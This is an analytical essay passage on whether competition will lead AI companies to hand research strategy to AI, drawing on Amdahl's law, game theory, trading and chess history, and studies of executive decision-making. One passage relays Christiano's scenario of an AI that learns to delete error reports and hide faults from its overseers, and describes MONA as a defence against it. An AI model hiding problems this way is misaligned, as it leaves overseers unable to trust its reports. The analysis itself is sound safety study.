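Lifland and colleagues stress that making a company's overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making its employees 1.7 times as productive. By Amdahl's law, if employees' work takes half the time and experiments take the other half, making the employees 1.7 times as fast makes the whole only 1.26 times as fast.

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using its most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

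Suppose the staff are right anyway. If AI makes part of the work 12 times as fast but the whole only 1.7 times as fast, that part must have taken about 45% of the time before AI. The other 55% takes as long as before, so it now makes up about 94% of the total. Even if AI did its part instantly, the total speedup would rise only from 1.7 to 1.8 times, unless AI also took over some of the other work.

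If the true gain is 3 times, the accelerated work originally took about 62% of the time, and the ceiling is 2.6 times. Both calculations are rough, since they treat progress on an index as if it were the time a project takes. But they show how much the results depend on a number from an informal poll. They also don't identify the work that wasn't accelerated. It could be people reading results and deciding what to do next, as it must be for the speed objection to hold, or it could be training runs.

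METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic also removed the analysis behind the finding. The finding doesn't contradict what OpenAI's researchers said about computing power, because experiments could take up most of a project's time without stopping progress.

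That list of possible limits did not include human judgement, but METR did ask how people and AI work together. Staff said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and that fully autonomous work contributed less, although METR saw signs that this would soon change. So Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled its pace while its researchers stayed in control. Outsiders can't tell from the published figures how much faster the research would go without them.

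## Would competition make rivals hand strategy to AI?

A company might keep people in charge of its research direction even if letting AI choose would make the research faster. It would hand over the choice only if it expected the benefit of the extra speed to outweigh the harm from the AI's mistakes, and that benefit depends partly on what its rivals do.

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the fullest argument that companies would hand strategy to AI. It responds to Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which compares routes and shows the best one but leaves the driving to a person. An agent would carry out its choices itself.

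Gwern's first reason for expecting agents to replace tools is speed. If a person accounts for half of a trading program's decision time, Amdahl's law limits the speedup from improving the program to a factor of two. The better the program gets, the more the company gains by removing the person. The company may even prefer an AI that is worse in most other ways if it is much faster or cheaper.

The second reason is that agents learn better than tools, because they can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and when to stop. An agent can also do whatever a tool does, by not acting, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern adds that the agent would need enough data to learn when not to act.

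People have already handed many tactical decisions to AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to build it. Claude took about 16 actions per instruction when it made most of the planning decisions, compared with about 8 when users kept control of the details, so users who hand over the planning get more work from each instruction. But even the planning decisions in a coding session are mostly tactical, and an agent can write and run its own code all day towards a goal that a director set.

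Ngo's remark about the redundant chief executive, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, is more directly about strategy. Ngo expects that once the chief executive has gone, companies will merge their separate AI services into one system that makes and carries out decisions, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. However, a chief executive who accepts everything the AI recommends adds almost no delay, so removing that person saves little more than a salary. Competition might therefore leave the chief executive in place, even though the AI already makes the decisions.

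Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, are concerned with cost as well as speed. They warn that companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on expensive human checks of AI decisions or lose to competitors that do. They write that AI systems "will not need to plot for influence if it is freely handed over". Andrew Critch illustrates the same worry with a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies buy software that recommends business decisions, then let it manage staff directly, and eventually some replace their chief executives with it. Companies that automate fewer decisions fall behind.

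These arguments are all about the direction of the pressure. Whether it is strong enough to make rivals hand strategy to AI depends on how much a company gains from speed and how much it loses from the AI's errors.

### A game with two companies

Two hypothetical rival companies, A and B, must each decide whether to keep strategy with people or hand it to AI. Each company's expected private cost from AI error, e, is the chance that the AI chooses badly multiplied by what this would cost that company. The table gives A's profit first, then B's.

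| | B keeps human strategy | B hands over |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human strategy** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 − e |
| **A hands over** | 5 − e, 1 | 3 − e, 3 − e |

When e is 1, A does better by handing strategy to AI whatever B does. If B keeps human strategy, A gets 4 by handing over and 3 by not doing so. If B hands over, A gets 2 by handing over and 1 by not doing so. B is in the same position, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both hand over and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if neither had.

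More generally, handing over is better against a cautious rival if 5 − e is more than 3, and against a rival that has handed over if 3 − e is more than 1. Both conditions hold when e is below 2. Both companies then hand over and get 3 − e each. For any e above 0, this is less than the 3 they would each get if both stayed cautious, because their speed advantages cancel out while errors still reduce their payoffs. When e is above 2, neither company hands over.

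The game leaves out any benefit from faster research itself. If both companies also earned an extra 1 because better products arrived sooner, handing over strategy would leave them worse off only if e were above 1. Handing over could then be good for both, at least if the AI's mistakes harmed nobody else.

It also assumes that both companies know e. Gwern points out that people's preferences differ, so someone will probably choose agents. Differing estimates of the risk have the same effect. If e is really 3, but each of ten companies independently has a 10% chance of believing it is below 2, there is a 65% chance that at least one hands strategy to AI. In the two-company game, that mistake would also cut the careful rival's profit from 3 to 1, although the rival would still do better by keeping people in charge.

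The companies might promise each other not to hand strategy to AI, but it is unclear whether that would work. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds a similar dilemma among firms that replace workers with AI and so lose some of the spending that keeps them all in business. Each firm does better by automating, even if all of them acknowledge that restraint would raise profits, so talk alone changes nothing. Hila (2026) is more hopeful in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, which concerns individuals who rely on AI without checking it. Hila argues that communication and institutional norms can prevent the worst outcome, partly because people who deal with each other repeatedly can reward cooperation.

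Repeating the two-company game makes restraint easier to sustain. If e is 1, a company that breaks a promise not to hand strategy to AI gains 1 immediately, but gets 1 less in every later round if its rival responds by handing over permanently. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least 50%. If e falls to 0.2, that chance must be at least 90%, so restraint becomes harder as AI becomes more reliable. Restraint also requires that the companies can see who has handed over, which is difficult when research is secret, and that the first breach doesn't decide the competition permanently.

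### How much is a lead worth?

The game's cut-off of 2 is the value of being ahead of the rival, which varies widely in practice. In the training-cost project with ten-day pieces and 30 days of experiments, removing people altogether saved only 2.5 days out of 34.5. If the laboratory spends $2 million a day on training, halving the cost saves $1 million a day, so finishing 2.5 days early is worth $2.5 million. Letting AI choose the direction would not be worthwhile if it added a 10% chance of wasting $30 million. But if the first laboratory to finish wins a $500 million contract and the runner-up gets nothing, saving 2.5 days could easily justify the risk.

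Small leads can also add up. A laboratory that takes 32 days for each such project instead of 34.5 will be about four weeks ahead after a year, or more if each result speeds up the next project, as can happen in AI research. But imitation limits the advantage. If the slower laboratory can copy a result within four weeks, by reading a paper or studying the finished product, it can keep people in charge without ever falling far behind.

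In military rivalry, losing may hurt much more than winning helps. Suppose being ahead is worth 1, being behind is worth −4, and e is 2. If only one country hands strategy to AI, it gets 2 instead of 3, so neither wants to go first. But if the other has already handed over, holding out gives −1 and following gives 1. Each country will hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same, and a false rumour could be enough to make both hand over. Credible inspections could solve this problem without changing either country's interests, which they could not do in the original game.

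*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that people will find it harder to keep meaningful control as fighting becomes faster than human decisions. Most choices in combat are tactical, but responding to an early warning of nuclear attack is highly strategic, and leaders may have only minutes to decide. The paper points out that human judgement has prevented escalation at such moments. It also cites simulations in which AI models tended to recommend rapid escalation, sometimes including nuclear strikes, which suggests that e could be very high here. Those simulations date from 2024 and used much weaker models than today's.

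### Who pays for the AI's mistakes?

A company deciding whether to hand strategy to AI counts only the losses it expects to bear itself. Suppose AI error causes an expected loss of 10 for each company that hands over, but the company bears only a tenth of it. Then e is 1 and both companies hand over. Each loses 1 compared with both keeping people in charge, and everyone else loses 18. If each company had to bear the full loss, neither would hand over. Bengio and colleagues fear that developers will take the rewards while society deals with the consequences.

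When a loss is spread across an industry, each company bears a smaller share if there are more companies. *The AI Layoff Trap* models firms that weigh what automating a task saves against their own share of the lost demand, assuming adopting AI involves no other friction. If automating a task saves a firm 1 and costs all firms together 3, a firm in a market of two loses 1.5 and doesn't automate. In a market of four it loses only 0.75, so all four automate and end up worse off. An accident that made the public distrust every AI company could work the same way, since the company responsible would bear only part of the damage.

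Sometimes the company does bear most of the cost. The SEC, the US markets regulator, found that faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders over 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. It also found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight lost more than $460 million. *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reports that the losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, and that an SEC official said the firm had put both itself and the markets at risk.

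The Knight case shows that a fast system can nearly destroy its owner before people work out what is wrong, although Knight's software was not AI. A poor research strategy would probably do its damage more slowly, and the damage would be harder to trace to whoever chose the strategy. A laboratory would bear most of the harm if its AI picked a dull research programme, but if the AI released a dangerous system, most of the victims might be outsiders.

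### Handing over without deciding to

In the game, the company hands over strategy in a single choice. In practice, authority can move to AI through many small choices by people who aren't thinking about strategy. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a worker can do a task personally or give it to AI. The company cares about the quality of the result, but the worker also cares about the effort saved. As a result, workers in the model always give AI some tasks that the company would be better off having them do themselves.

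People's use of programming agents is consistent with this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of proposed plans, and that by default Claude Code no longer asks users to approve each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. So far, users seem to be giving up the approvals that matter least, and the rejected plans suggest that they still make real decisions about what to do.

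People may be more willing to hand over control when they can take it back. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had participants act as competing firms and gave some of them a pricing algorithm. Participants relied on it more when they could override its prices. A director might similarly let AI choose the next project because the choice seems reversible, even if staff and computers would already be committed by the time anyone could judge it.

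A director can also lose authority while still signing every decision. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) draws on an older distinction in economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. If an AI lists the options and describes their advantages, it may have made much of the decision before the director sees the list. The company that trained the AI also has some influence. In Park's experiments, training a Llama model to follow its developer's values made it much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an extreme case in which institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and gradually remove it, until people can still vote and sign but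 no longer have power.

Christiano has described one way that training on short tasks could produce AI with long-term goals. Suppose a developer wants an AI to write good code. Reviewers could read the code and reward what they approve of, or the developer could run the code and reward whatever works well during the first hour. Running the code usually gives better results because it catches problems that reviewers miss, so a developer that relies on approval alone may fall behind competitors. But an AI rewarded for a good first hour could learn to delete error reports or hide complaints. Christiano guessed, very roughly, that there was a 40% chance that such tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using similar methods.

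If the developer finds out about the tampering a week later and trains the AI not to do it, the AI may learn to leave the reports alone, or it may learn to hide problems for more than a week. The developer might then start checking after a month, and training would favour an AI that plans even further ahead, although nobody had decided to build one with long-term plans.

One objection is that employers have good reason to fix the cause when their AI hides faults, because this harms them just as an employee falsifying the accounts would. Christiano thought developers could usually train away any fault common enough to hurt profits quickly, but that the quick fix might only teach the AI to hide things better. He thought there was a good chance that developers would use a proper solution if an easy one existed.

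Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a possible solution called MONA. The AI optimises only the immediate reward for each step, which includes an overseer's judgement of whether the step will be useful later. This prevented several kinds of multi-step cheating that ordinary reinforcement learning produced, even when the researchers couldn't detect the cheating. The tests used small artificial settings, so they don't show how much performance a company would sacrifice on real research. As with Christiano's approval-directed agents, the AI can plan no further ahead than its overseer can judge.

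Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the worry from companies to whole societies. As AI replaces people in work, culture and government, institutions need people less and gradually stop serving them. AI-led organisations can gain ground even if no organisation changes who is in charge. Suppose AI-led companies produce half of an industry's output and grow by 10% a year, while the others don't grow. After ten years, the AI-led companies will produce about 72% of the output.

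Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only the feedback that makes things worse. They describe a society moving towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often resisted new technologies and changed how others used them. Jedlička also emphasises that people act on what they expect, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Expecting AI to take over could therefore lead to strikes, boycotts or new laws long before it happened, which would make handing strategy to AI less attractive. But expectations could also encourage the handover, since in the military version of the game a country hands over as soon as it believes its rival will.

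### What happened in trading and chess

High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within tiny fractions of a second, is the clearest case of competition pushing people out of decisions. When a price changes on one exchange, firms race to trade at the old price on another before anyone updates it. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) studied these races on the London Stock Exchange in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. Their data, described in NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, covered 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, including the failed attempts needed to identify who lost each race.

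There was about one race a minute in the shares of each of the largest British companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and together made up about a fifth of trading volume. The average race was worth only about half the smallest price step, but the researchers estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide.

Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses in London. If six firms shared 80% of the worldwide prize equally, each would have about $670 million a year at stake before costs, which is more than Knight lost in its disaster. The comparison is very rough, since the leading firms may differ between markets, but it helps explain why firms didn't put people back into each trade after the disaster. Gwern thinks no firm in this business could be profitable with many people in the loop.

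As in high-speed trading, a research company that needs a person to approve each step can lose the race if only the first to finish gets paid. However, a laboratory doesn't lose a discovery by being a thousandth of a second late. Trading firms learn almost immediately whether a trade made money, whereas a laboratory may wait a year to learn whether it chose a good research direction. People at a trading firm can also decide before the market opens which markets to enter and how much to risk. Trading shows that firms will hand over tactical decisions under extreme pressure, but it is weaker evidence that they would hand over strategy.

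Teams of people and chess programs are a better comparison for a director who chooses among an AI's suggestions. Gwern describes how the human role in these teams shrank. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters could leave most of the moves to their programs and still add a lot by choosing between suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now mostly contribute by preparing opening moves before the game.

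In this case people lost their role because they made the moves worse, which is close to Ngo's point about the chief executive. Human choices went from valuable to harmful in roughly a decade. Players could find out whether their choices were helping because chess has a fixed goal and every game ends with a clear result. They also risked very little by trusting the program, since a bad move could only lose them a game. Under those conditions, e is close to zero and even a small advantage justifies handing over the choice of moves. A laboratory director can't replay the year with the other project, so if AI does become better at choosing research directions, laboratories will probably find out much more slowly than chess players did.

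### Could keeping people in charge be an advantage?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. Barak argued that most of an AI system's intelligence comes from training a very large model to predict data, which produces a tool, and that a comparatively small amount of further training turns the tool into an agent. He gave the example of GPT-3.5, for which he said 99.9% of the computing went into the first stage. He accepted that people will build useful agents and did not argue that humans must always stay in the loop.

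The figure describes a model several generations old, and developers have since made large gains in coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning. Even if the division still holds, it only describes where the intelligence comes from. A company could still put a small agent in charge of a large tool and let the agent choose the strategy, so specialisation does little to weaken the competitive argument. Specialisation does suggest that a company could keep people in charge without giving up much intelligence, because they could direct the same large model.

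Customers, investors and partners may prefer to deal with companies that people run, which would weaken the pressure to hand strategy to AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that the companies that thrive in the long run will treat checking as part of production and build a reputation for reliability that rivals can't easily copy. Fast companies that don't check enough build up hidden liabilities. In the two-company game, if keeping people in charge brings in extra business worth 1, handing over is worthwhile only if e is below 1, instead of 2. If the extra business were worth more than 2, neither company would hand over, even if the AI never made a mistake.

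This could matter a great deal in medicine or banking, where customers already care who is responsible. It probably matters less for research inside a laboratory, because customers see the product and not how the company chose its projects. Customers who trust human-led companies for their reliability would also have less reason to prefer them if AI-led companies proved equally reliable. If the chief executive still signs every decision, outsiders may not know that an AI is making them. Unless someone can check, a company could then have both the extra business from appearing human-led and the extra speed from using AI.

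## Are strategic decisions too rare to slow research?

A company gains from handing strategy to AI only if it loses time by leaving strategy with people. Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that the company loses very little time, because leaders rarely need to make strategic decisions quickly and AI can do most of the preparation. If so, being ahead is worth almost nothing in the two-company game, and even a small risk of AI error is enough to keep people in charge.

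### Why strategy can wait

Drexler accepts that competition will push many tactical decisions to AI, since a missile-defence system or a trading program that waited for human approval would lose. But a strategic plan guides action over a long period, so deciding well matters more than deciding quickly. People may also disagree about what they want from a strategy, which is a reason to leave the choice with them.

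Drexler argues that people could still make the decisions even if AI would make better ones, because an AI good enough to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. It can describe the costs, benefits and risks of each option separately, and discard only the options that another beats on every count. At the decision after task 40 in the training-cost project, the AI might offer to carry on for a small but likely saving, or to move the computers to an unfamiliar training method that could save much more. The director could choose between those plans in an afternoon, though people might need weeks to work them out.

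Leaders can also decide in advance. Drexler gives the example of US nuclear strategy, which allows for an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice because planners have already spent decades revising it. The laboratory could agree at the start to move the computers to another project if the first 40 tasks cut costs by less than 5%. The AI could apply that rule as soon as task 40 ended.

That leaves events that nobody planned for and that call for a new strategy faster than people can think. Drexler expects these to be rare, especially when leaders have had excellent AI advice. When one happens, a leader could make a quick gut choice from a list of good options, or could already have approved a strategy that gives AI a lot of freedom. Drexler concludes that the risks would grow and the benefits shrink as leaders gave up more authority, so they will probably keep it unless someone more powerful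 removes them.

A rule agreed in advance covers only the results people foresaw, and research often produces unexpected ones. If task 38 reveals a way to make finished models much cheaper to run, a rule about training costs won't help. A strategy that gives AI wide freedom in an emergency hands strategy to the AI for as long as the emergency lasts, and the AI may also be the one deciding that there is an emergency. Drexler's exception for leaders who lose their jobs also matters, because a board that blames slow decisions for lost sales could replace the chief executive with someone more willing to rely on AI.

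In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, Timothy B. Lee looks instead at how long a decision takes to carry out. He imagines an AI that can draw a perfect blueprint for a factory in five minutes. Building the factory would still take months or years, so spending a week or a month reviewing the plan would barely delay the opening and might improve the factory for years afterwards. If construction takes two years, a month of review adds about 4% to the schedule.

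Waiting for a strategic decision matters more when the work is quick. With ten-day pieces and 30 days of experiments, the training-cost project took 34.5 days, so a five-day wait would add about 14%. Without the experiments, the same wait would more than double the project's length, from 4.5 days to 9.5.

Lee adds that many banks and healthcare companies could already work much faster if they cut back on oversight. They don't, because a serious mistake would cost them more than the extra speed is worth. This is good evidence that competition doesn't always reward the fastest company, at least in heavily regulated industries. But Lee doesn't expect superintelligence, so the factory example doesn't cover what would happen if AI also greatly sped up the work of building.

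### How often leaders decide, and how long they take

Studies of real organisations suggest that strategic decisions are rare but slow. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, studied eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, when their technology and competitors were changing quickly. Eisenhardt followed only one or two decisions at each firm, explaining that strategic decisions are too infrequent to study many.

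The ten decisions took between 1.5 and 18 months, counting from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, to a commitment to act. The five decisions at the four faster firms averaged 2.4 months, and the five at the slower firms averaged a year.

*How Long Does It Take To Make a Decision* (Hickson, 1986) also found that strategic decisions usually took about a year. It covered 150 decisions in the public and private sectors, which took from a month to four years. Most were interrupted, and one cause is disagreement. Eisenhardt says disagreement delayed decisions in an earlier study of 25 cases, *The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes* (Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret, 1976).

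These delays would be a serious problem if research became much faster. If research moved at ten times today's speed, a 12-month decision would take as long as ten years of progress at today's rate. Even the quickest decisions Eisenhardt studied, which took 1.5 months, would take as long as 15 months of progress at today's rate.

However, leaders spend only part of the 12 months thinking about the decision. *Better Decisions Faster*, by the consulting firm Marakon Associates, reports a 2003 survey of executives at 187 large companies. The companies' top teams met for about 250 hours a year and spent only 37 of them on strategy. If a team made 12 strategic decisions a year, it would have about three hours to discuss each one together, though individual executives would also spend time preparing. Most of the 12 months therefore probably goes to analysis, persuasion and waiting for the next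 meeting. AI could shorten the analysis, but it may help less when executives disagree.

The survey also suggests that strategic decisions may be rare because leaders run out of time to make them. Nearly half of the executives said their meetings often ended before reaching the most important strategic issues. Marakon, which advises companies on how to make decisions, believes that the main limit on growth in value at most companies is how many good decisions top managers can reach in their time together. If so, leaders are already a bottleneck, and strategic decisions may be waiting for them even though few get made.

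Leaders can decide much faster than they usually do. One firm in Eisenhardt's study, which it calls Triumph, took six weeks to set a new strategy, choose a new product, schedule three product releases and rewrite the budget for the coming year. Another, Omicron, spent about 12 months deciding whether to change its strategy and six more choosing the new one.

The faster firms used more up-to-date information than the slower firms and compared more alternatives at once, so they didn't save time by skipping the analysis. Triumph's executives also planned for the worst outcome of each major decision, which is close to Drexler's idea of deciding in advance. AI could help with all of this, so the human part of a strategic decision might take much less than six weeks.

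The same study is less favourable to Drexler's claim that quality matters more than speed. The faster firms generally did better. One firm took 18 months to decide on a new product, and its sales fell by 30% the following year. Another missed its opportunity and went bankrupt. Eisenhardt calls the evidence tenuous, since many other things affect a firm's performance, and eight firms is a very small sample.

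Later research is mixed. *Deciding Fast* (Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed two senior managers at each of 117 British firms about a recent strategic decision. One rated the decision's speed and the other rated its quality. In fast-changing markets, quick decisions tended to be better when there was plenty of room to grow, but worse when growth was hard and a mistake could be fatal. AI companies face rapid change and have had plenty of money to invest, which suggests that speed would help them, but they also face fierce competition. The surveyed firms had fewer than 500 employees, so the results may not apply to the largest AI companies.

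### When would leaders run out of time?

Suppose a laboratory's leaders make 12 strategic decisions a year and spend five days on each, or 60 days in total. If research becomes g times faster and decisions arrive g times as often, they will need 60g days a year and will run out of days when g is about 6. If each decision takes only one day, they will run out when g is about 30.

These figures use all 365 days of the year. With 240 working days, the limits are 4 and 20. More generally, for N decisions a year at d days each and D available days, the limit is

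g = D / (N × d)

Delays would become serious before the leaders reached this limit. If decisions come up at random and vary in length, then by the queueing formula used earlier for a reviewer, the leaders would settle a five-day decision an average of about 6 days after it comes up at today's research speed. At five times that speed, the average would be 28 days. In that time, the laboratory could do as much research as it now does in 140 days.

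Current speeds are well below the limit. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which would imply 120 days of strategic decisions a year for these leaders. That is demanding but possible. The researchers Forethought consulted thought abundant AI labour might achieve a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. The limit of 6 is within that range and the limit of 30 is above it, so the time each decision takes matters. But the limit exists only if decisions come more often as research speeds up. The table shows how the limit changes with that assumption if leaders spend all 365 days a year on strategic decisions.

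| How the number of decisions grows | Limit at five days each | Limit at one day each |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to research speed | 6 times | 30 times |
| Half grow in proportion, half stay at today's rate | 11 times | 60 times |
| Doubles when research is four times as fast | 37 times | 925 times |
| Does not grow | No limit | No limit |

It isn't clear which row is most accurate. Faster research should bring some decisions sooner, such as whether to continue a project, because they come up when results arrive. It may hardly affect others, such as whether to open an office in another country, which depends on customers and laws. Eisenhardt's later article *Strategy as Strategic Decision Making*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, assumes that decisions on which the whole company depends arise much more often in fast-changing markets. That suggests strategic decisions would become more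 frequent, but it is an assumption, and we can't tell from it by how much.

Leaders could also keep making 12 decisions a year even if research ran at six times today's speed, with each decision covering six times as much research. Per unit of research, they would have a sixth as many chances to change direction as they have now, and half as many as an equally fast laboratory that made 24 decisions a year. A poor choice could then waste six times as much research before anyone reconsidered it. AI would also make all the choices that came up between those decisions.

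### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect the number of important decisions to grow quickly. They argue that once AI can replace human researchers, it will probably produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. They estimate that by the time AI contributes as much research as people do, its contribution will be growing at least 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%.

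To show what this would mean for decisions, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

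This is a reason to doubt that a quick gut choice is good enough in an emergency, although the Kennedys didn't have a list of options from a superhuman adviser. People might make worse choices under such time pressure even if they still made every decision themselves.

People's brains would work no faster during this decade, and many institutions would keep their present schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US drug regulator, which must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance. They suggest this may be why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. If technology moved ten times as fast, 15 days would bring as much progress as 150 days do now. A company that let AI make all its strategic decisions would still have to wait for the meeting.

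If research ran ten times faster than today, the leaders in the load calculation would need 600 days a year for their decisions at five days each, but only 120 at one day each. Whether people could keep up therefore depends on how much time each decision needs and on whether decisions would come ten times as often.

The missile crisis example probably overstates how much decisions would speed up. Faster research in 1962 would not by itself have made ships cross the Atlantic sooner or diplomats reply more quickly. A crisis gets shorter when the other side's weapons or decisions get faster, so the time available to decide depends partly on whether rivals have handed their decisions to AI.

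MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should start preparing for these challenges now, not that leaders should let AI decide. They say AI cannot take over all of them, partly because some will arrive before AI is good enough to help. Preparing early, like Drexler's rules, would mean making some decisions before they become urgent. It would relieve the pressure most for problems people can already foresee, such as new weapons or the legal rights of AI systems.

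### The choices between strategy and tactics

So far, we have counted only the biggest decisions. Research also involves smaller choices that affect its direction, such as which experiment to run next, which surprising result to follow up and which line of work to drop. These come up far more often than 12 times a year, so strategic decisions are not rare if these choices count as strategic.

Management researchers don't agree on what a strategic decision is. *Defining Strategic Decisions*, part of a management textbook, quotes the definition Mintzberg and colleagues used in 1976, that a strategic decision is one that is important in terms of actions, resources or precedents. It criticizes this definition because importance is subjective, and describes a 2018 proposal to define strategic decisions as those with sharp trade-offs.

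The two definitions can give different answers. Suppose a researcher has enough computing time to test only one of two promising ideas this week. The test uses few resources and sets no precedent, so the decision isn't very important by the first definition. But it involves a sharp trade-off, because testing one idea means giving up the other, at least for now.

In the training-cost project with ten-day pieces, many of the ten choices about the next step would be of this intermediate kind, and all ten together took 2.5 days. A director who made these choices for 20 such projects a year would spend 50 days on 200 choices. Adding the 60 days for the larger decisions brings the total to 110 days a year at today's speed. If both kinds of decision became more frequent in proportion to the speed of research, the director would run out of time at about 3.3 times today's speed, instead of 6 times.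 Other people could share the smaller choices, but each project would still have to wait 2.5 days for someone to make them.

Drexler would let AI make many of these choices while keeping strong human oversight of larger ones, such as how to invest resources. This would remove most of the delay, and it means counting the choice of the next experiment as a tactical decision.

However, many small choices can add up to a strategy. Mintzberg (1979) defined a strategy as a pattern in a stream of decisions, and found that almost all strategies are at least partly emergent, meaning that the pattern forms partly without anyone intending it. Suppose an AI picks an experiment every day and always prefers the one most likely to cut training costs by a measurable amount. Each choice looks sensible, and people can check the result within a day. After a year, the laboratory has made many small improvements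 but has never tried a different kind of model, because no single experiment on one looked likely enough to cut costs. The director may have approved every major decision without ever deciding to rule out other kinds of model.

This makes strategic decisions hard to count. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) criticised research on organisations for assuming that decisions can be identified and the process behind each one separated from everything else. Hickson also found it virtually impossible to say when a decision begins and ends. The figure of 12 a year may count formal approvals by leaders, while much of the laboratory's direction comes from choices that nobody records as decisions.

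If choices like these count as tactical, Drexler's reply is strong. People could keep making the large decisions even if research ran several times faster than it does today, and a rival that also handed those decisions to AI would gain little. But AI would already have much influence over where the research went. If the choices count as strategic, people would control more of the direction, but they would slow the work much sooner, especially where there are no long experiments to wait for.

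One way to tell the difference is to ask how much work a choice commits before anyone can judge it. Dropping an idea for good and reassigning the team is harder to reverse than dropping it for a week, even if the same AI recommends both on the same afternoon. This test would catch the permanent change, but it would miss the year of small improvements, because each experiment was easy to reverse. To notice that pattern, someone would have to look at many choices together. A director who did this one day a month would spend 12 days a year on it. If research moved ten times faster and each review covered the same amount of research as before, the director would need to spend a day on review about every three days, or roughly 120 days a year, although the AI could keep working during the reviews.

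## Can people steer without holding up the work?

The director's monthly review takes a day, but the AI can keep working during it. Drexler thinks the human roles that matter most for safety could all work this way. *Reframing Superintelligence* describes a laboratory where AI systems develop better AI systems, so each improvement speeds up the next. Having people take part in every round may slow this down, but they can guide and monitor the work while the rounds continue.

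People would give the AI their assessments as feedback. For example, they might try new training methods in real products and report which ones helped, and the AI managing the research would move computing power towards those methods. Monitors would watch where information and resources were going and what each new component could do.

Drexler makes this claim only for basic research, such as work on algorithms and training methods. A better training method affects nobody outside the laboratory until someone builds a product with it, whereas many products need a lot of human involvement during development. But this distinction is less clear inside an AI company, because the company uses each new model to do the next round of research. A flawed model could damage the company's own code long before it reached a customer.

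### Work that carries on during the decision

People can guide the AI without delaying the work only if it has something useful to do while they think. Suppose the director takes five days over the decision after task 40, and there is an 80% chance that the decision will be to carry on. If the AI waits, it loses five days whatever the director decides. If it keeps working, there is usually no delay. One time in five, the director moves the computers to a different project, which starts five days late, and the laboratory throws away five days of work. So the average delay is one day instead of five.

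The discarded work costs almost nothing if the computers would otherwise have stood idle. If another team could have used them, at $200,000 a day, the average waste is $200,000, which is probably worth paying to save four days.

Steering without holding up the work gets harder as AI gets faster. If the AI combined the results of its tasks itself and the project needed no long experiments, the AI would finish the remaining 60 tasks in little more than a day. The director would come back after five days to a finished project and could decide only whether to use the result. If the project included 30 days of experiments, spread evenly throughout, the AI would get through about a quarter of the remaining work in those five days, so the director could still change a good deal.

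An AI that runs far ahead also has to guess several decisions in a row. If each stage builds on the one before and the director agrees with each guess 80% of the time, 2.7 of every five stages will be usable on average. At 95% agreement, 4.3 will be. So running ahead wastes the least work when the AI can predict the director's choices, which is also when the director changes the least. A director who would have to throw away four later stages to correct the first may decide to accept the first as it is.

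### Review before anything leaves the laboratory
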